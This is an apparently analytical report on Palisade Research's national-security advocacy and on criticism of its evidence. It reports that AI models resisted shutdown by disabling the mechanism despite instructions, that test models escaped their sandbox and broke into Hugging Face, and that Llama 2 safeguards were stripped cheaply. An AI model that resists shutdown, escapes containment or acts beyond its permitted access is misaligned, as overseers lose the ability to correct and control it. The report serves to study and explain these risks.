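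Palisade differs from ControlAI mostly in what it asks officials to do first. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and *A Narrow Path* started from the assumption that AI threatens extinction. Palisade tries to convince officials that the danger is real. It did not call for a ban in its 2025 appeal, but it did complain that the government has almost no ability to limit dangerous systems, including ones that can improve themselves with little human input. Palisade went further in an undated advertisement, *Senior AI Researcher*, where it gave its aims as slowing "potentially dangerous research" and speeding up technical safety work. The two organisations therefore seem to want some of the same things. An official who dislikes ControlAI's conclusion can still find Palisade's briefings useful, but should know that Palisade also has a view about what should follow from them.

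### AI risk as a national security problem

All four advertisements list the same risks: loss of control, recursive self-improvement, catastrophic misuse and the "rapid and exponential pace" at which AI is gaining abilities. Palisade Research's *National Security Expert* argues that organisations in and around the national security community increasingly face these risks, beyond more familiar ones such as autonomous weapons, and must understand them to do their jobs. It does not give separate arguments for each risk, but most of the reasons are clear from Palisade's other writing and the nature of the work.

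Misuse is the easiest risk to explain to a security agency, which already deals with hostile states and terrorists. AI could help them break into critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Safeguards built into a model offer limited protection once its developer publishes its weights. In 2023 Palisade removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Loss of control is harder to fit into an agency's usual work because there may be no enemy. CNAS (2026) warned national security organisations that training alone can lead an AI system to pursue the wrong objectives. The problem may get worse as systems become more capable. An agency that relies on such a system for intelligence or operations would be exposed even if its defences against foreign spies were perfect. Palisade is particularly concerned about systems that can copy themselves, which would be much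 harder to shut down. It says officials have shown significant interest in this risk because they find it concrete. Hostile groups could also release such a system deliberately, as they release computer worms today.

Recursive self-improvement matters to security officials partly because it could change the balance of power quickly. A country or company whose AI does most of its research might pull far ahead before its rivals' intelligence services noticed. Rushed testing would also make loss of control more likely. Palisade points out that AI companies are trying to build fully autonomous AI researchers, while the government has limited capacity to assess the danger.

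The pace of progress is an indirect risk because it makes every other estimate go out of date. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it spends the money, and an assessment of what AI can do for an attacker may be wrong well before then.

Kasten needs help making this case to people who work in secret. According to the advertisement, he used to do contract work in the field and held a security clearance for some time, but he has less recent experience inside government. His official biography doesn't mention the clearance. Palisade wanted someone with more recent experience who would use "exceptional judgement" about whether and when to approach former colleagues. This caution is sensible, because intelligence officers may distrust a friend who contacts them to promote a policy.

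### The August 2026 interview and the Hugging Face break-in

Kasten's interview with AI Governance Watch in August 2026 covered some of the same topics for a business audience. He and the interviewer discussed misuse, concentration of power, the automation of work by AI agents, and how better models are changing the balance between cyber attack and defence. Optro, which hosts the podcast, adds that they talked about short-term and long-term risks and the need for effective policy to manage them. The published summaries do not give his arguments, so it is unclear which risk he thinks is most urgent or which policies he recommended.

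The worry about concentration of power is that AI could let a few people control a country or an economy. Rulers and executives have always needed many others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. AI agents that do the same work would remove this check. In March 2025, a LessWrong reader warned of a permanent dictatorship, and Kasten apparently did not address the concern, but in the interview he counts concentrated power among the risks worth discussing.

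AI helps both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw, and AI agents can search for flaws cheaply and at all hours. A defender can run the same models on its own software first, with the advantage of having the source code. But large organisations are often slow to install fixes because these can break other systems. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, slow organisations will suffer most. Kasten gave company security chiefs practical advice on preparing for this and on dealing with policymakers. Security chiefs can help officials because they often see new kinds of attack before the government does.

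They had just seen an example in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into it. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI then disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the platform. The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records from the attack.

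The break-in supports Palisade's warnings better than most laboratory demonstrations do, because the agents attacked a real company without being told to. But they were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so the break-in is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

In a post on X quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Ladish asked what it meant that the most advanced systems were "breaking containment and hacking other AI companies". Kasten is not known to have commented publicly on the incident, although he may have discussed it in the interview, which took place three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. No congressional testimony, press quotation or signed article by him is known from his time at Palisade, apart from forum posts. Ladish seems to do more of the public speaking, and he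 also discussed Palisade's research at length in *All Compute Is Food*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

### Criticism of Palisade's evidence

One critic complained that nearly everything Palisade published before 2025 told scary stories and had little to do with AI agents. A staff member who had joined in November 2024 largely agreed, saying that Palisade had begun with "scary demos" and tests of hacking ability but was moving away from the demos because just scaring people isn't very helpful. The move was incomplete, as Palisade had spent a lot of staff time that year on a robotics project that probably wouldn't demonstrate any of the main steps in its argument.

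The staff member defended looking for results that provoke a strong reaction. Surprise often means people have learned something that changes their picture of AI, and Palisade also wants its research to inform experts. This approach is reasonable for teaching but creates a problem for policymakers. If Palisade chooses examples because they are striking, officials will learn what AI can do at its most alarming and may overestimate how often AI behaves that way.

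One weakness of Palisade's best-known finding, that some models resist being shut down, is that a model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may simply be unsure which instruction comes first. Palisade responds that some models disabled the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to. In a later version with a robot, explicit instructions made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials, so confusion may explain only part of the behaviour.

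Neither result shows why the models resisted. Representative Scott Perry overstated the findings when he cited Palisade in a House hearing and said that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals". The models might have had goals of their own, or training might have taught them to get past anything that stops them from finishing a task. Palisade favours something close to the second explanation, writing that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at their tasks. Such models could still be dangerous, but the remedy would be for companies to change how they reward models in training.

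In its 2025 appeal, Palisade acknowledged the wider limitation that research of this kind mostly yields "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions. It planned to investigate when and why models misbehave by systematically varying the instructions, settings and models in 2026, and by examining the inner workings of models whose weights are public.
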